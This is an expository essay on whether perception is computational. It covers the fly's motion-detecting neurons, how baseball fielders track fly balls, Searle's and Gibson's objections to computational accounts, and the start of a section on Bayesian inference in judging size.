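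Large motion-sensitive neurons in flies also respond most strongly at the same frequency when the stripe width changes. *Neuronal representation of visual motion and orientation in the fly medulla* gives this frequency as 2 to 5 cycles per second for steady motion in blowflies.

The detector also makes a distinctive mistake when a spot switches between light and dark as it moves. If a spot lighter than the background counts as +1 and a darker one as −1, a dark spot moving from A to B gives −1 × −1 = +1, the same as a light one, which is correct. But if the spot is light at A and dark at B, the product is +1 × −1 = −1, which is the output for motion from B to A. So a pattern that swaps light for dark at each step should seem to move backwards, and it does, to people and many other animals. Psychologists call this illusion reverse-phi.

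Leonhardt, Meier and colleagues (2017), in *Neural mechanisms underlying sensitivity to reverse-phi motion in the fly*, showed such patterns to flies walking on air-cushioned balls. The flies turned with the stripes when they jumped four degrees at a time and kept their contrast, but turned the other way when the contrast flipped at every jump. At high speeds, depending on the stripe width, the flies turned with the pattern again. Researchers on human vision have often explained such changes by proposing that people have two motion systems, only one of which is susceptible to the illusion. In the fly, a single model based on delay and multiplication reproduced both the reversal and its disappearance, using filter settings from earlier work.

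More than one algorithm is consistent with these results. Leonhardt and colleagues point out that some schemes based on brightness gradients also predict reverse-phi, and that a scheme measuring "motion energy" is mathematically equivalent to the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector's correlation of signals. Two procedures with identical outputs make the same mistakes, so we can tell them apart only by examining their intermediate steps.

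### Barlow and Levick's veto

In 1965 Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed a different scheme to explain how some cells in the rabbit's retina respond to motion in one direction. Like the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, theirs has two inputs and a delay, but it cancels the response to motion in the opposite direction instead of amplifying the response to motion in the preferred one.

In this example, A excites the cell immediately, and B inhibits it after a delay of 20 milliseconds. When the spot moves from A to B, the excitation arrives at 0 milliseconds and the inhibition at 40, too late to block it, so the output is 1. When the spot moves from B to A, both arrive at 20 milliseconds and the output is 0. Engineers would call this an "and-not" gate, because the cell responds to A and not B.

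One half of a Hassenstein–Reichardt detector would also give 1 and 0 for these two movements. But a flash on A alone makes the Barlow–Levick detector respond, since nothing cancels it, while the product in the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector is 0. If a cell multiplies, two flashes in the preferred order should produce more than the sum of the responses to each flash alone. If it uses a veto, two flashes in the opposite order should produce less than that sum. An experimenter who could record from the right cell could therefore find out which scheme it uses.

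### Finding the cells

The cells that detect motion at each point in the image were hard to find. In the 1970s physiologists identified large neurons deep in the fly's visual system whose voltage rises for motion in one direction and falls for motion in the other, like the output of the detector's subtraction. But these neurons collect signals from much of the visual field, so motion at each point had to be detected before the signals reached them. Each point has its own column of cells, and one layer of the column alone contains more than 60 cell types. Anatomists had drawn most of these types, some as early as 1915, but the cells were too small to record from.

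Genetic tools changed this by letting researchers breed flies in which a single type of cell glows when active or stops sending signals. In 2013 a group including Borst used a glowing indicator of calcium, which rises in active neurons, to examine two cell types called T4 and T5. Each had four subtypes, one each for upward, downward, forward and backward motion. T4 cells responded to moving edges that brightened the area they crossed, and T5 cells to edges that darkened it.

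Silencing T4 cells removed the fly's turning response to moving bright edges, and silencing T5 cells removed the response to dark ones. When both were silenced, the large neurons stopped responding to motion. Borst and colleagues add that none of the tested cells that feed T4 and T5 responds selectively to direction, so the distinction between left and right first appears in T4 and T5 themselves.

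Haag, Arenz and colleagues (2016), in *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly*, then tried the two-flash test on T4 cells, using a telescope to aim light at neighbouring points of the fly's eye. On one side of the small region that a T4 cell responds to, the first flash amplified the response to the second when the flashes followed the cell's preferred direction, as Hassenstein and Reichardt's scheme requires. On the other side, the first flash suppressed the response to the second when the order was reversed, as Barlow and Levick's scheme requires. Haag, Mishra and Borst (2017), in *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons*, found the same arrangement in all the subtypes of T4 and T5.

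The cells therefore seemed to combine both algorithms in a detector with three inputs. A slow signal from the side where preferred motion begins amplifies a fast signal from the centre, and a slow signal from the opposite side suppresses it. Haag, Arenz and colleagues suggest that the combination helps because suppression makes the signal more selective before any subtraction takes place. Half of a Hassenstein–Reichardt detector distinguishes directions only weakly when its signals are spread out in time, and noise easily disrupts a subtraction between two large, similar signals.

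The wiring fits this scheme well. In 2019 a team at the Janelia Research Campus published a reconstruction of a block of fly brain containing seven columns, made from electron microscope images. The team identified every type of cell that feeds T4 and T5, and where on the receiving cell each one makes contact. A T4 cell gets signals from Mi1 and Tm3 cells near its centre and from Mi9 on the side that preferred motion reaches first. On the far side, its inputs are mainly Mi4, C3 and CT1. Recordings show that the central cells respond quickly and briefly, while Mi9 and Mi4 respond slowly. This difference in speed produces the delay, without a separate delay component.

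The layout also sets the direction of motion each cell detects. Drummond, Zhao and Borst (2026) studied the shapes of these neurons, about 6,000 on each side of the brain, in *Population morphology implies a common developmental blueprint for Drosophila motion detectors*. The branches where a T4 or T5 cell receives its inputs point in the opposite direction to the motion it responds to. This orientation determines which neighbouring point supplies which input, so it has the same effect as choosing whether to delay A or B.

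### How a cell can multiply

Neurons add inputs easily, but it is less obvious how one could multiply them. Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, recorded the voltages of T4 cells and the five main cell types that feed them, and found a mechanism that depends on removing inhibition.

In the dark, Mi9 cells are active and release glutamate onto the T4 cell. The glutamate opens channels in the T4 cell's membrane, and current leaks through them, which weakens any excitation. When a bright edge enters an Mi9 cell's receptive field, the Mi9 cell becomes inactive and the channels close. If the edge is moving in the T4 cell's preferred direction, excitation from Mi1 and Tm3 cells arrives just afterwards. The membrane's resistance is now higher, so the same current produces a larger voltage than it would have a moment earlier.

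We can see why this resembles multiplication by using some made-up numbers. Suppose the cell's voltage, on a scale from 0 to 1, is its excitation divided by the sum of its excitation, its inhibition and a fixed background leak of 1. Suppose also that the inhibition is 2 in the dark.

- With excitation of 1 and the inhibition still on, the voltage is 1/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.25.
- With the inhibition off but no excitation, it is 0/(0 + 0 + 1) = 0.
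- With excitation of 1 and the inhibition off, it is 1/(1 + 0 + 1) = 0.5.

The two events together give 0.5, while their separate effects add up to only 0.25. Exact multiplication would give 0 in the first case, so Groschner and colleagues are right to call the operation "multiplication-like".

They also measured the resistance directly. It rose to about 147 per cent of its starting value just before the voltage climbed, but only for bright edges moving in the preferred direction. When they genetically removed the glutamate receptor from T4 cells, this peak disappeared and the cells became less selective for direction. Their response to motion 60 degrees away from the preferred direction was about 90 per cent of their best response, compared with about 73 per cent in normal T4 cells.

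Flies whose T4 and T5 cells lacked the receptor also behaved differently. They turned too much in response to bright edges but normally in response to dark ones. When walking controlled the position of a dark bar, normal flies kept the bar in front of them, while the altered flies did no better than chance. This is unusually good evidence for a step in an algorithm, because the experimenters could remove the step and see what went wrong.

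It is less clear whether and how T5 cells multiply their inputs. The same receptor is missing from the branches where they receive those inputs, so they cannot multiply in the same way. Gruntman, Romani and Reiser (2019), in *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway*, recorded T5 voltages and found only suppression of the wrong direction, with no amplification of the right one. The earlier experiments had measured calcium, so the amplification may happen when the cell converts its voltage into a calcium signal. If so, T4 and T5 both amplify, but at different stages and by different mechanisms. Otherwise, the simple account of T5 needs changing.

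### Where the simple algorithm was wrong

The 1956 detector predicts the turning of beetles and the voltages of the fly's large neurons very well, but the fly does not carry out the detector's steps exactly.

The original 1956 detector handles light and dark with one multiplication, because the product of two negatives is positive. The fly splits brightness into two channels, one for increases and one for decreases, and detects motion separately in each. This makes reverse-phi harder to explain, since a light spot that turns dark sends its signals into different channels, which should not mix. Leonhardt and colleagues propose that the separation is imperfect. In their model, each channel keeps 10 per cent of the unfiltered brightness, which is enough to produce the illusion. The 1956 detector therefore predicted the illusion correctly, though the fly probably produces it in a slightly different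 way.

The subtraction also happens in a different place. Hassenstein and Reichardt put one at every point of the image, but in the fly it happens as the large neurons add up signals from many points. T4 and T5 cells excite the large neurons directly and also excite intermediate cells, which inhibit the large neurons that prefer the opposite direction. When experimenters silenced the intermediate cells, the large neurons still responded to their preferred direction, but their voltage no longer fell for the opposite one. They also began to respond to patterns containing opposite motions, such as the expanding scene a fly sees when it moves forward. Borst and colleagues conclude that the subtraction mainly serves to distinguish one kind of self-motion from another rather than, as people once thought, to compensate for a weak direction signal. The more recent *Multilevel visual motion opponency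 in Drosophila* finds opposing signals at several successive stages, where some cells may subtract and others may do something closer to division.

T4 and T5 cells each receive signals from at least seven or eight types of cell, more than even a three-input detector needs. Silencing one of these types, Tm3, mainly impairs the detection of fast edges, which suggests a role for that input. But an earlier experiment found that silencing Mi9 or Mi4 did not affect how flies turned, which is a problem for any account that gives Mi9 the central part in multiplication. Borst and colleagues warn that such negative results are hard to interpret, since the silencing may have been incomplete, the test may have been the wrong one, or other cells may have compensated.

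The optomotor response is less simple than the classic experiments suggested. In *Long-timescale anti-directional rotation in Drosophila optomotor behavior*, flies that saw bright patterns of very high contrast turned with the motion for about a second, then turned against it until the motion stopped. The 1956 detector does not account for this reversal. The reversal may come from later stages that use the motion signal, in which case it is not evidence against the detector, but a full explanation of how flies steer would have to include it.

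### Searle and the frog's eye

Someone could accept all these findings and still think the word "algorithm" has become unnecessary. Searle argues for this using a 1959 paper, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. He quotes its description of a type of nerve fibre that does not respond to changes in general lighting, but fires when a sharp edge of any shape moves into its part of the scene and keeps firing if the edge stops there. Searle says he has never heard anyone call this mere hardware and ask which program the frog is running. He thinks the "computational level" is "just irrelevant" once we understand how the frog's visual system works. In his view, a program that matches the brain's activity is only a pattern in that activity, with no causal powers of its own.

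This does not describe what scientists did in the fly's case. Groschner and colleagues understood the T4 cell at the level of membrane channels, and they presented their result as an account of how it multiplies. They could be wrong to describe it this way, but Searle's own example is less physiological than he suggests. The passage mentions a nerve fibre, but no channels, transmitters or voltages. Most of it is about which stimuli make the fibre fire and which differences between stimuli do not matter. It states roughly what function the cell conforms to, but not how the frog's eye produces that result.

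Searle is right that the algorithm is not an additional cause of what the cells do. Currents through T4's membrane alone cause its voltage to rise. The question is whether a cell-by-cell description of those currents would explain everything that the algorithm explains.

A list of connections would not explain how a fly detects motion. *Polyadic synapses introduce unique wiring architectures in T5 cells of Drosophila* describes a wiring diagram of an entire fly brain, with about 100,000 neurons and 100 million synapses. Most of those synapses contact several cells at once, and nobody knows what this does for the fly's vision. The diagram shows that Mi9 contacts one side of a T4 cell, but not that Mi9 is slow or why its slowness would matter. Researchers also didn't need the complete diagram to work out the main steps. *Connectomes*, a review from 2026, counts motion detection in the fly among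 the clearest successes of the period before such diagrams existed. Physiologists already had the algorithm, so they knew to look for two neighbouring inputs, a delay and a nonlinear combination.

Searle could strengthen his objection by replying that he meant full physiological knowledge, including every time constant and current, and that a useful hint for researchers is not an explanation. With that much knowledge, one could simulate the fly's whole visual system and correctly predict its response to any stimulus.

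The simulation would show that this fly's best speed doubles when the stripes become twice as wide, but the algorithm explains why. The delay fixes how many stripes per second give the strongest response, so stripes twice as wide must move twice as fast to pass at that rate. The same explanation covers the thrips, although Urca and Lehmann did not record from any thrips neurons. It also applies to cases nobody has tested. Doubling the time constant would halve the best frequency, whether the delay came from a slow cell, a long fibre or a slow chemical reaction.

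T4 and T5 illustrate the same point within one brain. They receive signals from largely different cells, which use different transmitters, and a list of their currents would make them look like two unrelated mechanisms. But both combine a slow signal and a fast one from neighbouring points, so that the result depends on which point is stimulated first. Similarly, in the mammalian retinal cells discussed in *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs*, excitation interacts with inhibition from a slightly different place, much as Barlow and Levick proposed. We could not say what these circuits share without describing them at this level.

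A follower of Searle might answer that "a slow signal and a fast one, combined so that the order matters" is physiology with the details left out. That seems fair, but physiology with those details left out is already a description of an algorithm, so anyone who gives this answer has given up most of the objection. Searle could still make his separate claim that such a description counts as computation only relative to an observer. But the order in which signals reach a T4 cell does not depend on anyone's interpretation, and neither does the trouble flies have keeping a bar in front of them when the multiplying step is missing.

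The objection does have some force against algorithms that rest on behaviour alone. For half a century the 1956 detector predicted what insects would do, but it was wrong about where the subtraction takes place and how many inputs the cells combine, and only physiology could correct it. Poggio, who worked with both Reichardt and Marr, says that Marr's levels go back to Reichardt. Reichardt would probably have agreed with the objection, since Poggio and Geiger report that he wanted to study behaviour, the flow of signals and the circuits together, using findings about the whole animal to decide which questions to ask about its cells. The open problem about T5 is a question of this kind. The cell's inputs have been documented since 2019, but researchers still have to find out whether it amplifies motion in the preferred direction and, if so, at what stage.

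## Catching a ball: predicting the flight or reacting to the image

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that a man who throws a ball high in the air and catches it again "behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations". The man may not know what a differential equation is, but Dawkins thought that "something functionally equivalent to the mathematical calculations is going on" at some subconscious level.

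The first remark is only an as-if description. The man conforms to a function, since his hand ends up at the position the equations give for the ball. The second remark is about what happens inside him, and it is harder to assess because a brain might get a hand to a ball without predicting where the ball will go. Nobody can record from a running person's neurons the way researchers recorded from the fly's, so the evidence comes from where people run, what causes their errors and what they believe they are doing.

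### Predicting the landing point

Most of the research concerns a harder catch than Dawkins's, the one a baseball outfielder makes. He stands far from the batter and has a few seconds to reach a high ball. Psychologists call the question of how he does this the outfielder problem.

According to one theory, trajectory prediction, the fielder's brain estimates the ball's speed and direction, uses an internal model of how balls fly to work out where it will land, and sends him there. The calculation is short if air resistance is ignored. A ball with upward speed u and horizontal speed v stays up for 2u/g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and lands 2uv/g away. If both speeds are 20 metres per second, the ball lands after about 4.1 seconds, 82 metres from the bat.

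A real ball's flight is harder to predict. Air resistance shortens the flight and makes the ball come down more steeply than it went up, and spin bends its path. In *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) point out that a robot that caught balls by prediction would have to estimate everything that affects the flight, including the wind. Its prediction could easily fail if the ball was far away or there was glare. A brain that worked this way would have the same problems.

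### Optical acceleration cancellation

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman noticed that a fielder doesn't need to predict the ball's flight if he attends to how his gaze rises as he follows the ball. Suppose that he is standing exactly where the ball will land and, for simplicity, that there is no air resistance and the ball starts and finishes at eye level. The flight takes T seconds, of which t have passed.

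1. The ball's height is ut − ½gt². Because T = 2u/g, this is the same as ½gt(T − t).
2. The ball has T − t seconds left at horizontal speed v, so its horizontal distance from the fielder is v(T − t).
3. The elevation angle is the angle between the fielder's line of sight and the horizontal. Its tangent is the height divided by the distance. The T − t cancels, which leaves gt/2v.

So the tangent rises at a constant rate. With v at 20 metres per second, it rises by 9.8/40, or 0.245, every second until the ball arrives. If the fielder stands anywhere else, T − t doesn't cancel and the rate changes over time, as this table shows.

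| Time | Height of ball | Fielder at the landing point | Fielder 10 m too deep | Fielder 10 m too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15.1 m | 0.245 | 0.211 | 0.292 |
| 2 s | 20.4 m | 0.490 | 0.395 | 0.645 |
| 3 s | 15.9 m | 0.735 | 0.503 | 1.367 |
| 4 s | 1.6 m | 0.980 | 0.138 | ball has gone overhead |

The fielder who is 10 metres too deep sees the tangent rise by 0.21 in the first second, 0.18 in the next and 0.11 in the third, and then fall. The slowing means the ball will drop in front of him, so he should run in. The fielder who is too close sees the tangent rise faster and faster, so he should run back. A fielder who runs so that the tangent keeps rising at a constant rate cancels the acceleration of the ball's image. Psychologists call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation (OAC).

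The strategy also works for a moving fielder, or for a ball slowed by the air. Suppose the fielder keeps the tangent rising steadily until the ball comes down to eye level. The ball's height above his eyes is then zero, but the tangent, which is height divided by distance, is not. That can only happen if the distance has also shrunk to zero, which means the ball has reached him. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the flight. McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2001), in *Toward a Unified Fielder Theory*, also suggest why fielders might control the tangent and not the angle itself. A tangent that rises at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so the angle never reaches 90 degrees and the ball never passes overhead.

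A fielder who predicts where the ball will land could run there and wait, while one who uses OAC knows only whether to speed up or slow down, and should arrive at the same moment as the ball. *Implicit knowledge and motor skill* (Reed, McLeod and Dienes, 2010) reports that fielders on film mostly arrive with the ball. Spectators sometimes report a fielder waiting under a catch. Reed and his colleagues explain that a fielder who is already at the right depth may only have to move sideways, and can then get there early.

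### Balls hit to the side

OAC doesn't specify how to run sideways. Discover's *Catcher of the Fly* adds that people are bad at judging acceleration by eye. In 1995 Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser proposed the linear optical trajectory (LOT) theory, which might avoid both problems. According to LOT, a fielder runs so that the ball appears to climb along a straight line.

Let α be the elevation angle and β the horizontal angle between the ball and the place it was hit from. The image follows a straight line if tan α divided by tan β stays the same. For example, if tan α is 0.2 when tan β is 0.1, tan α should be 0.6 when tan β is 0.3. If the line curves down, the ball will fall short and the fielder should run in, and if it curves up, he should run back. A bend in a line may be easier to see than a change in speed.

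McLeod and his co-authors tested which of the two cues fielders respond to. They fired tennis balls from a roof towards six people and analysed 165 successful catches. For each catch, they worked out what the catcher had seen before starting to run in or back. In samples of 88 catches, the acceleration of tan α matched the direction of running 81 times, while the curve of the optical trajectory matched it 51 times, which is not significantly better than chance. The optical trajectory usually curved downwards whichever way the catcher needed to go.

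Fielders also tend to run along slightly curved paths, which McBeath's group had taken as evidence for LOT. McLeod and his co-authors offer a simpler explanation, that their catchers started moving sideways about a fifth of a second before moving forward or back, which alone would curve the path.

Supporters of LOT have other evidence. In *Navigational strategy used to intercept fly balls under real-world conditions*, Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2014) had 11 skilled catchers run for balls in a gymnasium while dots drifted across an entire wall behind the thrower. When the dots moved sideways with the ball, the catchers ran more forwards at first and then to the side. When the dots moved against the ball, they did the opposite. One would expect these changes if the catchers were trying to keep the ball on a straight line relative to the dots. So catchers do seem to use the background, which OAC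 alone cannot explain. But they may combine OAC with some other way of controlling their sideways movement.

### Changing the flight in mid-air

When a ball flies normally, all three theories predict that the fielder will run to the same place along much the same path. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren therefore tested them with physically impossible flights in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (2009). According to Brown University, eight varsity baseball players and four varsity softball players wore head-mounted displays and chased virtual balls around a space 40 feet square. On some trials the experimenters changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. They recorded the positions of the players' heads and gloves.

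If the ball's flight changes, a fielder who has worked out the landing point from the early part of the flight should keep running towards that point. If he is cancelling optical acceleration, he should speed up or slow down to suit the new motion. If he is keeping the image on a straight line, he should also change how he runs sideways, because staying on the line ties the image's vertical motion to its horizontal motion.

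The players moved as OAC predicts, running forwards or backwards to cancel the new acceleration. Fox News reported that they controlled their sideways movement separately. Warren concluded that fielders don't need to do "a lot of heavy computation in their heads" to predict where the ball will land.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that a fielder predicts the ball's flight only once, at the start, but weaker evidence against the idea that he makes a new prediction every fraction of a second, since a fielder who did that would also change course when the ball did.

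Dogs appear to catch in a similar way. For *How Dogs Navigate to Catch Frisbees* (2004), Shaffer and colleagues fixed small video cameras to the heads of two dogs. The dogs ran so that the Frisbee's image moved along a straight line at a nearly constant speed. If the Frisbee swerved sharply, they kept to the old line as long as they could, then settled on a new one. In *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008), McBeath, Nathan and colleagues count dogs catching Frisbees as support for OAC, while Wang and his co-authors cite the same study for LOT. The study can support both because an image that climbs along a straight line at a constant speed roughly satisfies both theories.

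Two dogs are a small sample, but Frisbees are a useful test because they glide on their own lift. An animal whose brain predicted a Frisbee's path as if it were a ball's would keep running to the wrong place. No dog could state the rule that describes its running. Searle, however, makes fun of the idea that his own dog was following a rule when it caught balls that bounced off a wall.

Some flights do fool people. When a batter hits a baseball almost straight up, heavy backspin slows the ball's horizontal motion on the way up and speeds it up again on the way down. McBeath, Nathan and their colleagues calculated that the path can come to a sharp point at the top, or even make a loop. A fielder who is cancelling optical acceleration should then run one way and back again, and professionals do stagger under high pop-ups despite plenty of practice. Former major league infielders agreed that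 the model matched their experience. But a fielder who predicted the flight from experience with ordinary fly balls might stagger too, so these mistakes fit OAC without ruling out prediction.

### Changing gravity

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, argue that fielders do predict, and that gravity is part of how they do it. In their model, the time the ball has left in the air is, at the start of the flight,

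2sω / gθ,

where s is the ball's real diameter, θ is the angle it takes up in the eye, and ω is the rate at which the line of sight is rising. This is less mysterious than it looks. Dividing s by θ gives the distance of the ball, and multiplying by ω turns this into its upward speed. Doubling the upward speed and dividing by g gives the flight time, as before. Once the fielder has the time, similar formulas give the landing point.

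To use the formula, the fielder's brain needs values for g and s, and wrong values would cause characteristic errors. If gravity were 10 per cent stronger than on Earth and the brain used Earth's value, its estimate of the time left would be 10 per cent too long. OAC does not use a value for gravity, so it should not produce this error.

The virtual-reality experiment produced usable data from eleven people. Each ball started 40 metres away and was due to land 3 metres from where the person had been standing. Gravity was normal, 10 per cent stronger or 10 per cent weaker. The ball disappeared after nine-tenths of its flight. Participants kept moving towards the landing point and pressed a button when they thought the ball was back at eye level.

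The running paths changed with gravity even before the ball disappeared. The predictive model reproduced these changes, but a model based on OAC did not, even when Aguado and López-Moliner gave it extra adjustable parameters. The best fit came from assuming that people combined Earth's gravity, weighted at about 19 per cent, with the gravity they were seeing. Participants also pressed the button later, relative to the ball's arrival, when gravity was stronger.

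This is good evidence that expectations about gravity affect catching, but it doesn't settle whether catchers predict the ball's flight or react to its image. The OAC-based model accounted for 94 to 96 per cent of the variation in running speed, compared with 98 per cent for the predictive one. The participants never found out whether they had been in the right place, and knowing that the ball would vanish may have encouraged them to predict its flight. Aguado and López-Moliner say that their model would be almost indistinguishable from OAC in the conditions that Fink, Foo and Warren used. This is plausible for the normal flights, but less clearly true of the ones altered in mid-air.

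Prediction has a clearer role in other parts of the task. McIntyre and colleagues (2001) reported in *Does the brain model Newton's laws?* that astronauts in orbit got ready too early to catch a ball moving at a constant speed, as if gravity were still accelerating it. People also seem to know quickly whether a ball is within reach, and Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) conclude in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that people don't judge this by optical acceleration. A fielder can use OAC to guide the run, but not to decide whether to try for the catch. It seems quite likely that people steer their running mainly by the image, and use expectations about gravity to time the grasp and to decide whether to try.

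### What catchers say about their own gaze

In their first experiment, Reed and his co-authors asked 18 people who considered themselves better than average at ball games to imagine a ball coming towards them from 20 metres away and explain how they would know which way to run. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze. He was a physics student who was trying to work out the answer on the spot, and he got the details wrong.

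Some of the others said that they relied on "experience", but couldn't say what it had taught them. The rest had a theory about the highest point of the flight. If it was halfway between them and the thrower, they were in the right place, and if it was nearer the thrower, they should run in. This can't be how they do it, because fielders set off in the right direction before the ball reaches its highest point. They also can't see when it reaches that point. In the worked example above, the ball starts to fall after two seconds, but the gaze of a fielder standing at the landing point keeps rising for another two.

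In the second experiment, Reed and his co-authors explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change for various throws. The students did well on balls that would fall short or go overhead. For a ball caught in front of the eyes, their accuracy was only 28 per cent, and most said that their gaze would go up and then down. They were as confident about this as about their correct answers.

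In the third experiment, nine students caught real balls while concentrating on their gaze. After each throw, they chose which of seven descriptions best matched how their gaze had moved. Film showed that their gaze had risen throughout, more and more slowly. For the catch nearest to eye level, one student chose that description. Six said their gaze had gone up and then stayed constant, and two said it had dropped dramatically at the last moment.

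The six were not far wrong, since the rise was slowing down. Reed and his co-authors reply that people in earlier work adjusted their running to changes of this kind at much steeper angles, so the changes were large enough to detect. But that shows only that something in the catcher detects them, and the catcher may still be unaware of them. The two who reported a drop were mistaken. Nine people are too few to show how common such mistakes are, but the reports would be wrong even if OAC were false, because film records of gaze don't depend on which theory of catching is true.

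These results cast more doubt on introspection than the case of the woman who notices no calculation when she sees a cup. Some of the catchers were wrong about whether their own gaze was going up or down, even though people can normally report this and the catchers had just been paying attention to it. In the third experiment, the better players were more confident but no more accurate.

Reed and his co-authors suggest that it may be useful that the catcher's beliefs don't affect the system that controls running. Someone who ran so that their gaze rose and then fell, as most of the students thought it should, would never catch the ball.

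### Gibson's direct perception

OAC seems to fit James Gibson's view that perception needs no computation. As Mace summarises it, perceivers extract "invariants", patterns in the light that stay the same while other things change. The steady rise of the tangent is a good example. For fast and slow balls alike, it means the fielder is in the right place, even if the fielder knows nothing about gravity.

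Gibson called this process information pickup and compared it to resonance, as when a string vibrates in response to one note. He said less about how pickup happens. In *The Problem of Information Pickup* (1975), an unpublished note for his students, he wrote that everyone at Cornell agreed that perceiving was an activity, but that they did not agree on its form.

Shimon Ullman, who studied vision at MIT, objected to this in *Against Direct Perception* (1980). He argued that a perceptual process is direct only if we can't usefully break it down into simpler processes, leaving only the physiology to explain. If simpler processes help explain how the light leads to what the person sees, then calling the whole process "pickup" leaves out that explanation. His main example was how people see the three-dimensional shape of a moving object.

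Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981), in *How direct is visual perception?*, made the related complaint that unless Gibson could say which properties people can pick up, he could explain any perception by saying that the person had picked up the property they perceived. A follower of Gibson has a fairly good answer about catching, because OAC specifies a definite property of the light and makes predictions that turned out to be right. But this doesn't answer Ullman's objection, because it doesn't explain how anyone detects the property.

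Detecting it takes more than one step. A fielder who follows the ball with his eyes keeps its image nearly still on his retina, so the image's position there is not enough to determine how steeply he is looking up. If his eyes are turned up 15 degrees in his head and his head is tilted back 20 degrees, his gaze is 35 degrees above the horizontal. Something in him has to combine these two angles, or do something equivalent, then register how the result is changing and adjust his speed. These steps are the kind of parts Ullman had in mind.

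According to *Gibsonian representations and connectionist symbol-processing*, Gibson's followers should be able to accept information-processing accounts of how pickup works, as long as nobody insists that the brain manipulates sentence-like symbols. They would have to give up the claim that there is no computation, but little else.

### A cheaper algorithm?

A defender of that claim might compare the fielder to the float valve in a cistern. We could write down a rule that describes how the valve keeps the water level constant, but the valve doesn't seem to calculate anything. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* treats OAC and LOT as cases of "prospective control", in which the fielder only has to move in a certain way relative to the ball's present motion. On this view, a fielder who stays in the right relation to the ball doesn't need to work anything out.

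The comparison is fair in that the valve and the fielder both work without a prediction of where things will end up. But an accelerating image does not move the fielder's legs directly, the way water lifts the float. The fly's steering is a closer comparison, and it shows that an animal can compute without predicting. A fly doesn't predict anything to stay on course, but its neurons still have to work out which way the image is moving.

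The contrast between heavy and light computation is also smaller than it first appears. Aguado and López-Moliner's formula for the flight time needs only a few multiplications and divisions. It uses the size of the ball and the strength of gravity, which OAC does not need, but nobody has shown that it would be difficult for a brain to compute.

Another way to compare the theories is to ask what an ideal catcher would do. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, simulated a catcher that had a model of how balls fly, saw less clearly away from the centre of its gaze, and ran more slowly backwards than forwards. At every moment it chose the movements that would best reduce its final distance from the ball, its uncertainty and its effort. The researchers did not build any of the catching strategies into the simulation.

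When the catcher had time to keep its eyes on the ball, it followed the strategies anyway. The tangent of the elevation angle rose at a constant rate, and the image moved along a straight line. When the ball was too far away to reach by running backwards, the catcher turned its back, sprinted towards where it expected the ball to land, and looked round again as it got near. OAC and LOT both failed to describe these catches. Willie Mays made a famous catch like this in the 1954 World Series, when he turned away from the ball and ran straight to the fence.

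The simulated catcher behaves as OAC describes, but it does so by predicting the ball's flight. People's running paths on normal flights are therefore weaker evidence that they use OAC, because a fielder could match it without using it. The simulation solved a large optimisation problem at every step, but this doesn't show that people do the same. Belousov and colleagues present their work as an explanation at Marr's top level, which covers what the catcher has to achieve and why. A simple rule might achieve almost the same thing.

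Reed and his co-authors describe how such a rule could arise. In 2003 McLeod and a colleague simulated small neural networks that took the changing angle of gaze as input and produced a backward or forward acceleration as output. They kept the networks that got closest to the ball, mixed their structures to make new ones, and repeated this. After about 50 rounds, they had a network that ran so that its angle of gaze rose at a decreasing rate, as people do, although nobody had given it the rule or any physics. Reed and his co-authors think people have the rule in a similar form, in the strengths of connections between neurons, and not as a sentence they could report.

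All of these would satisfy Dawkins's phrase "functionally equivalent", including the optimiser, the network and a fielder whose brain used the formula for the flight time. They differ in whether they have an internal state that corresponds to where the ball will land. Current evidence suggests that a person running for an ordinary fly ball probably relies mostly on an algorithm that needs little computation and has no such state, although the gravity experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Nobody has found the neurons that would carry out the algorithm's steps, so the case for it is much weaker than the case for the fly's algorithm.

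Hiding the ball partway through its flight would help to separate the two possibilities. A fielder who has predicted the landing point could still run to it, while one who relies on cancelling the acceleration of the ball's image could not do so without seeing the ball. Aguado and López-Moliner hid the ball for only about the last third of a second, and a fielder could do fairly well in that time by continuing at the same speed.

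## Judging size by sight and touch: whether the brain applies Bayes' rule

A fielder who reacts to the ball's image may need no assumptions about gravity, but judging an object's size or shape seems to require some assumptions, because many objects could produce the same image on the retina. *Probabilistic Inference and Bayesian Priors in Visual Perception* (Sotiropoulos and Seriès, 2015) gives the example of an elliptical image, which may come from an elliptical object or from a round one seen at a slant.

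Since Helmholtz, this ambiguity has been the usual reason for thinking that perception involves unconscious inference:

1. The retinal image is compatible with any number of scenes.
2. People nevertheless see one scene, and usually the right one.
3. So the visual system must add something to the image, namely assumptions about which scenes are likely.
4. Getting from an image and some assumptions to a conclusion about the scene is inference, and nobody notices doing it.

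A disc drawn light at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump, though a dent lit from below would give the same image. The philosopher Michael Rescorla, in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), reports the standard explanation that the visual system in some sense "assumes" that light comes from overhead.

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century minister and mathematician Thomas Bayes, makes the third step exact. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

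P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(e | h) is the likelihood, the probability of getting this evidence if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying them and dividing by the overall probability of the evidence gives the posterior, P(h | e), the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

Suppose a visual system starts with a probability of 0.9 for a bump lit from above and 0.1 for a dent lit from below. If both would produce the image equally often, the probability of a bump stays at 0.9. If the image also contains a glint that is 20 times as likely with a dent as with a bump, multiplying each starting probability by the relative likelihood of the glint gives 0.9 × 1 for the bump and 0.1 × 20 for the dent. The probability of a dent therefore rises to 2/2.9, or about 0.69.

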